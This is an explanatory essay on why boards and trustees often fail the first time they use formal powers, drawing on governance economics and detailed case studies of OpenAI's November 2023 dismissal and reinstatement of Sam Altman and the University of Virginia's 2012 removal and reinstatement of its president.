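# Why oversight bodies fail on the first attempt to use their powers

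## Formal powers and the first time they are used

An oversight body is a board, trust or committee that holds a formal power over the people who run an organisation. Examples include company boards, the trustees of charities and universities, and the trusts that own controlling shares in some companies. Their powers come from statute, a charter or a contract. In most years nobody contests these powers, because the overseers and the executives want much the same things or the overseers accept what the executives propose. Difficulties arise when a body first uses a power against the executives' wishes. Some of these decisions hold, but others are reversed within days. In November 2023, for example, the board of the AI company OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back.

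### Four powers

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) divide any decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and checking the results and setting rewards. Executives handle the proposing and carrying out, while boards handle the approving and checking. On their account, an organisation's top board always has the power "to hire, fire, and compensate" its top managers. In practice, oversight bodies often hold only some of these powers, which work differently from one another.

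The power furthest from daily business is the choice of directors, which in a company normally belongs to the shareholders. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. Directors cannot remove one another. The Delaware Court of Chancery restated that rule in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* in 2010, when it struck down a bylaw to shrink the board, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. A charter may also reserve seats for the holders of one class of shares, and then only that class can vote those directors out without cause. Such a clause can be used to give outsiders lasting influence over a company.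 Many nonprofit boards have no electorate, and the sitting members approve new ones.

Whoever appoints directors changes who makes decisions, but must then wait for the new directors to act, which may take months. The directors may also disagree with the people who chose them.

Dismissing a chief executive is quicker. Delaware law leaves the choice of officers and the length of their terms to the bylaws or the board, and a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting can normally dismiss one. But a dismissal doesn't itself stop any particular decision, and a deputy can carry on with the same plan.

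A veto, in the strict sense, is the power to refuse approval before an act. A merger, budget or product launch must wait until the body agrees, and the leader stays in post and may return with a revised plan. People often call dismissal a veto too, since it also frustrates a leader, but dismissal requires the body to act rather than withhold its agreement. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) compares prior approval with letting the subordinate go ahead while the superior keeps the power to halt the work later, at a cost. The superior then steps in only when the loss from leaving things alone exceeds that cost. If replacing a leader costs an organisation $5 million in delay and lost staff, a sensible board will tolerate any mistake that costs less.

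Some oversight bodies can only advise. They can embarrass a leader in public, but the leader may lawfully ignore their advice. Fama and Jensen give the example of parish councils in the Roman Catholic Church, which offer opinions while the clergy control the money. Lay councils in Protestant and Jewish congregations, by contrast, can approve or reject spending. At Virginia's public universities, the faculty and student representatives on the governing board have no vote, and the Code of Virginia lets the board exclude them from discussion of any matter.

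### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A board that signs whatever management puts in front of it has formal authority but not real authority. They attribute this gap to differences in information, and the first example they list is a board and its management.

In their model a principal (the superior) and an agent (the subordinate) face several possible projects that look alike until someone investigates. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, the agent with probability *e*, and each pays for the effort. An informed principal picks her favourite, worth *B* to her. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because a blind choice of her own might be disastrous. His favourite brings her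 *αB* on average, where *α*, a number above 0 and up to 1, measures how far it also serves her interests. Her expected payoff is therefore

*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)*,

where *g(E)* is what it costs her to inform herself.

A hypothetical board understands one proposal in five well enough to judge it (*E* = 0.2), while management understands nine in ten (*e* = 0.9). The board's own choice then prevails in 20 per cent of cases and management's in 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), although the charter gives the board the final decision in every case. In the remaining 8 per cent, neither knows enough to act. If *α* is 0.7, approving management's choice without understanding it still gives the board 70 per cent of its best result on average, so approving it is reasonable.

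In the model, such a board gains *(1 − αe)B* from a little more inquiry, so it has less reason to study harder when management is better informed and more trustworthy. Closer scrutiny also makes managers put less work into finding good projects, because they expect the board to overrule them. Managers who would do badly out of the board's favourite project are better off keeping the board uninformed. Aghion and Tirole add that real authority also moves downwards when superiors are overloaded, when decisions are urgent, and when rules require several superiors to agree. They remark that directors who take no interest until the annual report arrives usually have to accept it.

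Delaware law makes this dependence safer for directors by protecting those who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. University trustees are mostly donors and seldom experts in research or teaching. On Fama and Jensen's description, they are still somewhat better placed than corporate directors, because they also hear from faculty senates, appointments committees and outside reviewers.

This explains well why some boards never use their powers. It explains less well why others use them and fail, because in Aghion and Tirole's model an informed principal who overrules her agent gets her way. In the basic version the agent never resigns, because no outcome is bad enough. In a note, Aghion and Tirole quote a definition by the economist Herbert Simon that comes closer to the problem. Under this definition, a boss has authority only within the worker's "area of acceptance", the set of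 orders the worker is willing to follow. The sociologist Max Weber had already distinguished the right to give a command from the probability that anyone will obey it, and *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) applies this distinction to present-day organisations.

### Why the first use is a test

A resolution to dismiss a chief executive takes effect because other people act on it. An administrator closes an account, a bank changes a signatory, a deputy agrees to step in and the staff follow the deputy's instructions. Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016) build a theory on this observation in *Laws and Authority*. They define authority as the ability to influence what others do by what one says, and argue that it rests on people's beliefs about whether others will comply.

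In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, Myerson describes a game in which strangers sit in a circle and each secretly writes down one player's name. If all the names match, everyone gets $100 and the person named gets $200; otherwise nobody gets anything. Just before they write, someone puts a crown on one player's head. The crown doesn't change the payments, but everyone now has good reason to write that player's name because they expect the others to do so. In a contested dismissal, people may expect others to obey the board because the charter gives it authority, or to obey the chief executive because they have done so for years.

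A worked example in Mailath and colleagues' paper shows how little doubt it takes to undo an order. A driver gains 1 from ignoring a new speed limit but risks a fine, and the risk grows with the share of drivers who obey, because a lone speeder is easy to catch. In the example, a driver does better by obeying once more than half of all drivers obey. Some drivers are reckless and will always speed. They make up either one third or two thirds of the population, and nobody knows which; the chance that it is one third is one in four. A prudent driver treats her own prudence as evidence that there are more like her, and raises that chance to two in five. But even if every prudent driver obeyed, she would expect only 7/15 of all drivers to comply, slightly under half. So she speeds, and so does everyone else. If the prudent drivers had known that only a third were reckless, they could all have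 obeyed willingly.

Many employees would work under an interim chief executive if most of their colleagues did, but they do not know how many will leave with the old one. Funders have to guess whether the staff will stay, since money is of little use to an organisation that has lost its people. The staff also have to guess whether the funders, who pay their wages, will continue their support. A court can decide whether the board's vote to remove the chief executive was valid, though often too late to matter, and it will not order staff to keep working for an employer they want to leave. How much each group can then extract from the board through bargaining depends on what its members could get elsewhere.

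Mailath and colleagues next add a court that knows how many drivers are reckless. If it orders a speed limit only when a majority will comply, its orders work, partly because people know it is selective. If it once issues an order that most drivers ignore, the prudent ones never obey it again. A court that values the next period at least two thirds as much as the present one will therefore withhold an order that most drivers would ignore, even when it would do some good today. They suggest that the US Supreme Court faced a similar choice over the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, between a ruling that the government might have ignored and a dubious decision that kept the Court's authority intact.

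By the same reasoning, outsiders cannot easily tell why a power has gone unused. The overseers may be saving it, or they may suspect that it would fail. Most boards are also worse informed than the court in the model. They have no record of obedience, and much of what they hear about how staff feel comes from the executive they are thinking of removing. Fifty unanimous approvals of that executive's proposals do not show whether staff would obey a decision to remove the executive, because nobody had a reason to disobey the approvals.

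The comparison with drivers is imperfect because employees, unlike drivers, can confer. They can circulate a letter in an evening and count the signatures before anyone resigns, which removes much of their guesswork. Many first dismissals also happen quietly because everyone involved takes for granted that boards dismiss chief executives. Fama and Jensen note that the financial press regularly reports boards removing executives who had seemed dominant.

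### When a power survives

An oversight body's power survives its first use if the decision stands, the overseers who made it are not forced out because of it, and nobody cuts the power back afterwards. The first condition is not enough on its own, as a hypothetical case shows.

The nine trustees of an art museum must approve any sale from the collection. The director wants to sell twelve paintings to pay for a new wing, and the trustees block the sale by six votes to three. The donor who had promised the rest of the money then makes it known that he will give nothing while those six remain, and within five months five of them resign. Their successors leave the refusal in place, and nobody changes the approval clause in the charter.

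The decision stood and the clause is intact, but the trustees lost their seats because of the refusal. By the three-part criterion, the power did not survive. The new trustees have the same right as the old ones, but both they and the next director have a much clearer idea of what trustees risk by using it.

This may be too strict. If the paintings were irreplaceable, the departing trustees might think saving them was worth losing five seats, and a veto that works once may be worth having if it prevents permanent harm. It is therefore better to record the three conditions separately than to give each case a single pass or fail.

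The second condition is the hardest to establish. Terms expire, and people resign because of poor health or boredom. Delaware shareholders who remove a director usually don't have to give a reason, so an observer has to infer one from the timing and what people said. Cuts to a power can be just as hard to notice. An amendment that raised the museum's threshold for a refusal from five votes to seven would leave the veto in the charter but make it nearly useless.

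### Weak powers and bad decisions

If the museum's trustees had misread the accounts and the museum would have closed within two years without the sale, the donor's revolt would have saved it by forcing the sale through. The trustees' power to block the sale would have proved just as weak, but reversing their decision would have been right. A board with a secure power can also make a bad decision that stands for years.

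A power's strength and how well overseers use it are separate matters, though each affects the other. If trustees dismiss a leader without naming a successor or giving a reason, staff have to guess at both, and many will guess in the leader's favour. If the dismissal is then reversed, better preparation might have made it last under the same charter, so a single reversal is weak evidence that the power was inadequate.

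Evidence of whether overseers used a power well has to come mainly from the time of the decision: what they knew, whom they had asked besides the executive, and whether their reason fell within the purpose for which they held the power. Staff resistance is ambiguous evidence. Fama and Jensen observe that people who work together easily learn things about one another that their superiors do not see. Employees who rally to a leader may therefore know something that the trustees have missed, but they may also be protecting their jobs or the value of their shares.

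The purpose of a power depends on whom the overseers serve. A company director is a fiduciary, which the textbook publisher Lumen Learning defines as "a person to whom power is entrusted for another's benefit". Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe the corporation and its shareholders duties of care (making informed decisions) and loyalty (taking no private advantage). Directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, must also weigh that purpose. Charity trustees have no shareholders and owe their duties to the charity and its purposes. In the United States, a state attorney general usually enforces those duties. An employee who resigns in protest breaches no such duty, so overseers and employees in a dispute can be answerable for quite different things.

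The law can be unclear about whom the board of a public body must serve. ACTA, an American organisation of college trustees and alumni, reports that Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, asked whether the boards of the state's public universities must serve their institutions or the state. Jason Miyares, then attorney general, answered that their "primary duty" is to the Commonwealth, meaning the state, in an opinion that the blog Bacon's Rebellion quotes in *University Boards' Primary Duty is to the Commonwealth, AG Says*. His opinion is legal advice, not a court ruling, but on his reading a board member who backs the university against the state's wishes may be putting the wrong party first. The governor appoints the members and can also remove them.

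## OpenAI, November 2023: a board dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI is the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 the directors of the charity that controlled it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and within five days they had agreed to take him back. Much of what outsiders know about those days comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He sued the company, Altman and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, over what he called the betrayal of OpenAI's charitable purpose. A jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, but by then the main participants had testified under oath and many of their private messages were public. This evidence needs some care because Musk's lawyers picked many of the exhibits to support his case, and several of the witnesses had changed sides during the events they described.

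### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. The founders soon concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations would buy. In 2019 the charity set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The caps were generous. In an email that GeekWire found in court filings, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, noted that OpenAI's cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies and doubted that it constrained anyone much.

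The charity's board, which also governed the subsidiary, had six members in November 2023. Three were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of the independent directors held equity in OpenAI, according to its announcement of the dismissal (OpenAI, 2023).

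OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice, which the directors of an ordinary Delaware company cannot do. Any four directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive and remove him from the board. They did not need Microsoft's permission, as Confino (2023) pointed out at the time in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*.

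Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. It did hold a formal veto over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the approval of partners who had put in most of the capital, and Microsoft's first investment alone had made up 85 per cent of it. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers and held a licence to its technology. Siegler observes in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI* that Microsoft could therefore have hired OpenAI's people without negotiating for the right to use what they had built.

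### The complaints and the memo

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial), he said removing Altman hadn't been feasible until a series of departures left the board with a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors had left earlier in 2023.

The independent directors had complaints of their own. Toner and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Toner testified that she was "used to the board not being very informed". In a 2024 podcast quoted in the forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, she added that Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman testified that this arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons, and that he had never received any money from the fund. Piedmont Exedra reports that McCauley's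 testimony listed resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior managers had raised. She said the directors had come to doubt what the chief executive told them. They relied on him for much of what they knew about the company, so that doubt affected every other decision they had to make.

The three independent directors, probably through D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. He wrote a 52-page memo, alleging on its first page that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. He sent it only to those directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

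Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, supplied most or all of the screenshots and several of the stories. She passed on to Sutskever a claim from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he once ran. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Murati also told him of an allegation about a safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model, and he didn't ask the company lawyer whose opinion was at issue. In the memo he suggested colleagues the board might want to interview, but he didn't know whether anyone had interviewed them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him. He now thinks second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation.

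Murati's sworn answers support part of the memo. Futurism's *Under Oath* reproduces an exchange in which she says that Altman was "not always" candid with her, undermined her and pitted executives against one another. So the allegations may have been largely true even though Sutskever had done little to check them. But the directors had less independent evidence than the memo's 52 pages might suggest. They had heard from two senior insiders, Sutskever and Murati, and he had got much of his material from her. They were also about to make Murati chief executive, so their main witness would have to defend Altman's dismissal to the staff.

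### 16 to 22 November

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They told Murati that night, which gave her less than a day to prepare.

On Friday she phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Altman heard the news 10 to 15 minutes later, at noon in California. He testified that the directors would say only that he had not been consistently candid. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that he warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they told him it was too late to stop it.

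The directors said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples and said they expected a "seamless transition". They also removed Brockman from the board but announced that he would remain an executive. Brockman resigned within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a few other researchers. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

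By Saturday the directors were talking to Altman about a possible return. McCauley testified that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them of an "evil coup". Lawyers at Microsoft spent the day setting up a company that could employ OpenAI's staff. That evening Nadella forwarded Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who wrote that the papers were ready to file when the state office opened on Monday.

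That weekend the directors may also have discussed handing OpenAI to a competitor. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors of a proposal to merge with Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, which would take over OpenAI's leadership. He didn't know which side had approached the other. By his account, the directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. He said that he had been very unhappy about the proposal and that Toner had seemed the most supportive, but Toner has denied his account of her part. Sutskever was recalling a brief episode two years later and hedged several of his answers, so his testimony is limited evidence of who wanted the merger. If the call took place, though, the directors were still looking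 for someone to run OpenAI after they had dismissed its chief executive.

On Sunday the talks with Altman failed. D'Angelo was trying to find new directors whom everyone could accept, but Altman and Nadella told him that his proposed board didn't work. Murati, still interim chief executive, had by then rehired Altman, and she texted him that D'Angelo knew. The directors said in a second statement, which Murati refused to sign, that they stood by their decision. They then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Overnight, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she answered that they were going very badly.

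Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had worked late into Sunday to get the two men reinstated at OpenAI, and that hiring them would probably protect Microsoft's share price when markets opened.

On Monday 20 November OpenAI's employees sent the board an open letter threatening to leave for Microsoft's new subsidiary unless the directors resigned. They also complained that the board had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company". Murati signed first. Over 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Murati texted Scott that the board was close to resigning.

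With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so the other three still had a majority without Sutskever. They could lawfully have kept Shear in place indefinitely, but on Tuesday 21 November they settled with Altman. Late that night, Pacific time, OpenAI announced that he would return as chief executive under a board of three: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at this stage, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events.

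Altman and Taylor told staff in messages that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board (*Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*). Altman also wrote that "we didn't lose a single employee". Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, saying it no longer needed one, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

The board's power to dismiss its chief executive failed two of the three conditions for survival. The decision was reversed, and three of the four directors who made it lost their seats. The power met the third condition for the time being, because the settlement did not change the board's legal right to dismiss a chief executive. This assessment does not cover later changes to OpenAI's structure, including the 2025 restructuring.

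### The letter, the share sale and Microsoft's offer

According to one widely reported count, 745 of the 770 employees (97 per cent) signed the letter. Signing carried little risk because the threat was conditional, and the risk fell as more people signed. The letter also ended the board's best hope, that most people would keep working under a new chief executive while a few of Altman's allies left.

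OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. They held units in place of ordinary shares. The units entitled them to part of the company's future profits but could not be sold on a stock exchange. A pending tender offer would have let employees sell some of their units to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. By Monday the offer was "effectively dead on arrival", according to Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*. After Altman returned, the sale was on again.

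Lightcap texted Altman and Nadella that paying OpenAI's employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested units (those he had already earned). Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had worked with a figure of roughly $25 billion. An even split of the $25 billion among 770 people would give each about $32 million, though the holdings were surely very uneven. Sutskever's stake was worth about $4 billion on Lightcap's figures. He testified that he had not been worried about losing it, and on his lawyer's advice he refused to say what he thought it was worth.

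Microsoft gave the staff somewhere else to work. Employees who threaten to resign together normally face weeks of separate job searches, and some lose their nerve. OpenAI's employees could instead move as a group, under the same leaders, to a company that already had the computers and the licence. Microsoft had done the legal work for its new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., within about a day. On Tuesday Scott publicly promised to match the pay of anyone who resigned from OpenAI.

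Microsoft had good reason to honour the offer if it had to, even though $25 billion was nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring everyone "was definitely not my preferred thing", but he thought it would be worse if they went to Microsoft's competitors. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he said at the trial, "We wanted to hang on to the band". GeekWire reports his testimony that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI" by giving it scarce computers that Microsoft's own AI teams could have used.

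The offer also changed what the directors would get by refusing. Their duty was to the charity's mission, and they could have accepted the company's ruin if they believed the mission required it. A threat to destroy the company has little force against directors who think that way. Sutskever testified that OpenAI's executives told the board at a meeting that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner, he said, replied in effect that it would be consistent. Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and simply did not want his "hand on agi".

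Once Microsoft had made its offer, however, the board could no longer have stopped the work by refusing. Altman and most of the staff would have continued it inside Microsoft, with no charity overseeing them, leaving the directors in charge of a nearly empty company. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, also reports Toner's testimony that Microsoft's involvement made the staff's threat to walk out together much more believable. Toner thought this gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back.

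Nadella gave a more benign account of his motives, saying that he had wanted to help the board regain control of its employees and feared a mass departure would hurt both companies. He also complained that the directors never told him exactly what Altman had done, and called their handling of the dismissal "amateur city". His account is compatible with Toner's, because the offer would have strengthened Altman's bargaining position even if Nadella made it to guard against losing the staff.

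### Microsoft and the choice of directors

Microsoft also had some influence over who would oversee Altman next. On 21 November Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Smith to ask what they thought of candidates for the new board. The court first released the messages with the names blacked out. A later version, described in GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’*, shows that the Microsoft executives opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and that Nadella raised Bing Gordon's connections to Amazon, where Gordon had been a director. Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024.

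Musk's lawyers presented these texts as proof that a profit-making company had picked a charity's directors. Nadella answered that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his views. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed their successors. Microsoft didn't get everything it wanted. Smith called Summers "mercurial" and thought he was too risky a choice because he would help decide Altman's future, but Altman accepted him anyway.

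Microsoft had no formal say in who joined the board. But its offer gave Altman some of his leverage in the negotiation, so he had an obvious reason to avoid directors whom Microsoft disliked. None of the people Nadella suggested came from AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why, he said that he hadn't thought safety was the problem and that he had wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

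### Why the directors gave way

One common explanation is that the directors prepared badly, and the evidence for this is strong. They gave Murati, their new chief executive, less than a day's notice and their largest investor a few minutes', and they hadn't secured a successor who would defend the decision. Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" afterwards and would not tell her own team that her complaints had contributed to the dismissal. By Toner's account, Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision and didn't realize that this depended on her. But the directors could have asked Murati beforehand whether she would support them in public. Sutskever said the process was rushed, which he attributed to the board's inexperience.

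The directors had reasons for secrecy, though. The board had six members, and Altman and Brockman were certain to object, so the attempt would have failed if any of the other four had changed their mind. Sutskever believed that Altman would find a way to stop them if he knew. Consulting more people would have made a leak more likely. Telling Nadella a week earlier might have made him less angry, but it would also have given him a week to talk the directors out of it. A better-prepared board could have reduced this dilemma by hiring outside lawyers to interview witnesses in confidence, but it could not have avoided it entirely.

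The directors made things worse by not explaining their reasons. Altman, Nadella and the staff all had the same vague sentence to go on, and outsiders speculated. Without an explanation, employees who might have accepted the departure of a bad manager had little reason to accept Altman's. In December 2023 Toner spoke about the decision in an interview, and Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, reported her claim that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic. She did not give her fuller list of complaints until 2024, months after the board had lost.

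Still, a full explanation would probably not have been enough. Murati had supplied much of the case against Altman, and on Sunday night she texted him that the directors had taken her through all their reasons, yet her name came first on the letter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports her testimony that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process that people could trust. Sutskever, who wrote the memo, also eventually asked for Altman's return. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that he told the court he had feared the upheaval would destroy OpenAI, and that he described the reversal as "a Hail Mary".

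Loyalty to Altman was real and showed early. Senior researchers resigned on Friday, two days before Microsoft's public offer, and many employees posted messages of support online. But the number of signatures is a poor measure of that loyalty, because some people signed despite doubts about Altman or about safety under him. They included Murati, Sutskever and Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI. Campbell testified that she signed because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, where she expected even less attention to safety. Sarkariforms quotes her as saying that Altman's return seemed the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". How many others signed despite such doubts is unknown.

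It is harder to tell how much money mattered, since few people would admit to signing for the sake of a share sale. When most employees signed on Monday, they had a job offer from Microsoft but no public promise that it would make up for their lost equity, so Altman's return was the surest way to rescue the tender offer. After Scott made that promise on Tuesday, employees had much less to lose financially by leaving, which strengthened their threat to do so. Money could therefore have persuaded people with no particular attachment to Altman to sign, but the evidence doesn't show how many.

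Microsoft's offer best explains why the directors gave in when they did. They had wavered before it; Altman complained in his texts that they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". But on Sunday, with several researchers already gone and many more threatening to leave, they refused to bring him back and hired Shear. Two days later, after Nadella's announcement and the employees' letter, they settled. The announcement and the letter came so close together that nobody can separate their effects, and the employees might have found another employer without Microsoft's offer. But the employees named Microsoft in the letter as the place they would go, and Toner, one of the directors, testified that the offer changed her assessment.

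Poor preparation probably mattered most in the first two days. If Murati had told the staff on Friday afternoon what she had told the directors, many of them might have waited to hear more, and Microsoft might not have had to prepare for an exodus. By Monday, a better explanation from the board would hardly have persuaded 700 people to withdraw their signatures. Because better preparation might have changed the outcome, the board's failure does not prove that any dismissal of Altman was bound to fail.

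### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee the investigation, and in December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers held dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the report itself.

According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the earlier board and Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors had accurately described their decision and reasons on 17 November, had expected the dismissal to ease management problems, and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. It criticised them for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss him, but that his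 conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had also found that the board acted in good faith.

OpenAI's leaders read this as support for Altman, and the committee declared its full confidence in him. But the wording implies only that a reasonable board could have either kept or dismissed him, since his conduct did not mandate removal and the directors had acted within their discretion. The summary also includes no finding on whether Altman had misled anyone, which was the directors' central charge.

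The finding about safety has drawn more dispute. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. In his memo, however, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", and Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The finding and these accusations could both be right, because directors who cannot trust what a chief executive tells them about a safety review have an oversight problem even if every product is safe. Murati's testimony fits WilmerHale's finding better, since she said her own concerns were entirely about management.

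Shivon Zilis, one of the directors who had left earlier in 2023, testified that her greatest worry was that WilmerHale had not told the public what really happened. Zilis has children with Musk and was testifying at his trial, but her complaint is fair, because outsiders cannot check a summary against a report they have never seen. The committee was also in an awkward position, because Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he deserved dismissal would have reopened the crisis. But Smith's messages show that at least one of Altman's backers feared Summers would be too independent, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of either man.

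Whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman therefore remains open. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert witness, testified that a charity's board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and that it should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from him. Much of the sworn testimony supports the directors' claim that they were not getting the truth. That was a serious reason to dismiss him, and the kind their power was meant for. But they barely checked their evidence before acting on it, and they never heard Altman's side. The new board gave Altman back his board seat on the day OpenAI published the summary.

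## University of Virginia, 2012: trustees remove a president and reinstate her

On 8 June 2012 the two senior trustees of the University of Virginia asked its president, Teresa Sullivan, to resign. She agreed the next day, but on 26 June the trustees voted unanimously to keep her. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) gives the fullest account in *College and University Governance* (2013).

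The AAUP represents faculty and had called for Sullivan's reinstatement before its investigation began. Its investigators were all academics, and the trustees declined to meet them. Helen Dragas, who chaired the board, complained of "multiple errors of fact" in a draft but declined to correct them. The report is reliable on the sequence of events, most of which the board's minutes and the university's news service confirm, but it is less neutral on whether Sullivan deserved to lose her job.

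### The Board of Visitors

Virginia's governor appoints the university's trustees, known as the Board of Visitors, and both houses of the state legislature confirm them. In June 2012 the board had sixteen trustees, who served four-year terms that the governor could renew once. Most came from business. The student member could not vote, and the faculty had no member. Everyone interviewed by investigators from the American Association of University Professors said that the size of a person's donation to the governor's campaign mattered most in winning a seat. In Virginia Magazine's *High Stakes in the Boardroom* (2012), Robert McDonnell, the governor at the time, denied that politics influenced his choices.

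Under the Code of Virginia, the board appoints the president and can remove one by a vote of two-thirds of all its members, which in 2012 meant eleven votes. The board's own rules gave an executive committee of six the full board's powers between meetings. Two members were a quorum, so the chair (called the rector) and the vice rector could together lawfully act for the whole board. They could not have dismissed a president that way, but no rule covered a president who resigned at their request.

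The visitors had also grown used to letting administrators run the university. Sullivan's predecessor, John Casteen, was president for 20 years, and one person told the AAUP that administrators in that time could either "involve the board or manage it". They chose to manage it, largely through Leonard Sandridge, the chief operating officer, who carried messages between the president and the visitors and settled quarrels in private. Sandridge retired in July 2011 and nobody took over that role, which helps to explain why Sullivan did not know that Dragas was dissatisfied with her.

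### Eighteen days in June

In November 2011 the board had adopted a procedure for judging the president each year. Sullivan would assess herself, every visitor would comment, and a small committee would meet her and report to the full board. Dragas and the vice rector, Mark Kington, followed none of these steps. Instead, Dragas spoke to the visitors one at a time over several weeks. According to the AAUP, only one disagreed outright. Others went along with her, some because they assumed she knew the university better than they did. None of them asked for a meeting or contacted Sullivan.

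As a result, each visitor knew little about the others' views except what Dragas passed on. Heywood Fralin, who opposed the removal, said afterwards that he had "no idea" whether Dragas had the votes needed for a dismissal, according to The Hook's *Unanimous*. He also regretted not realising that he and any two other visitors could have called a meeting and demanded a vote.

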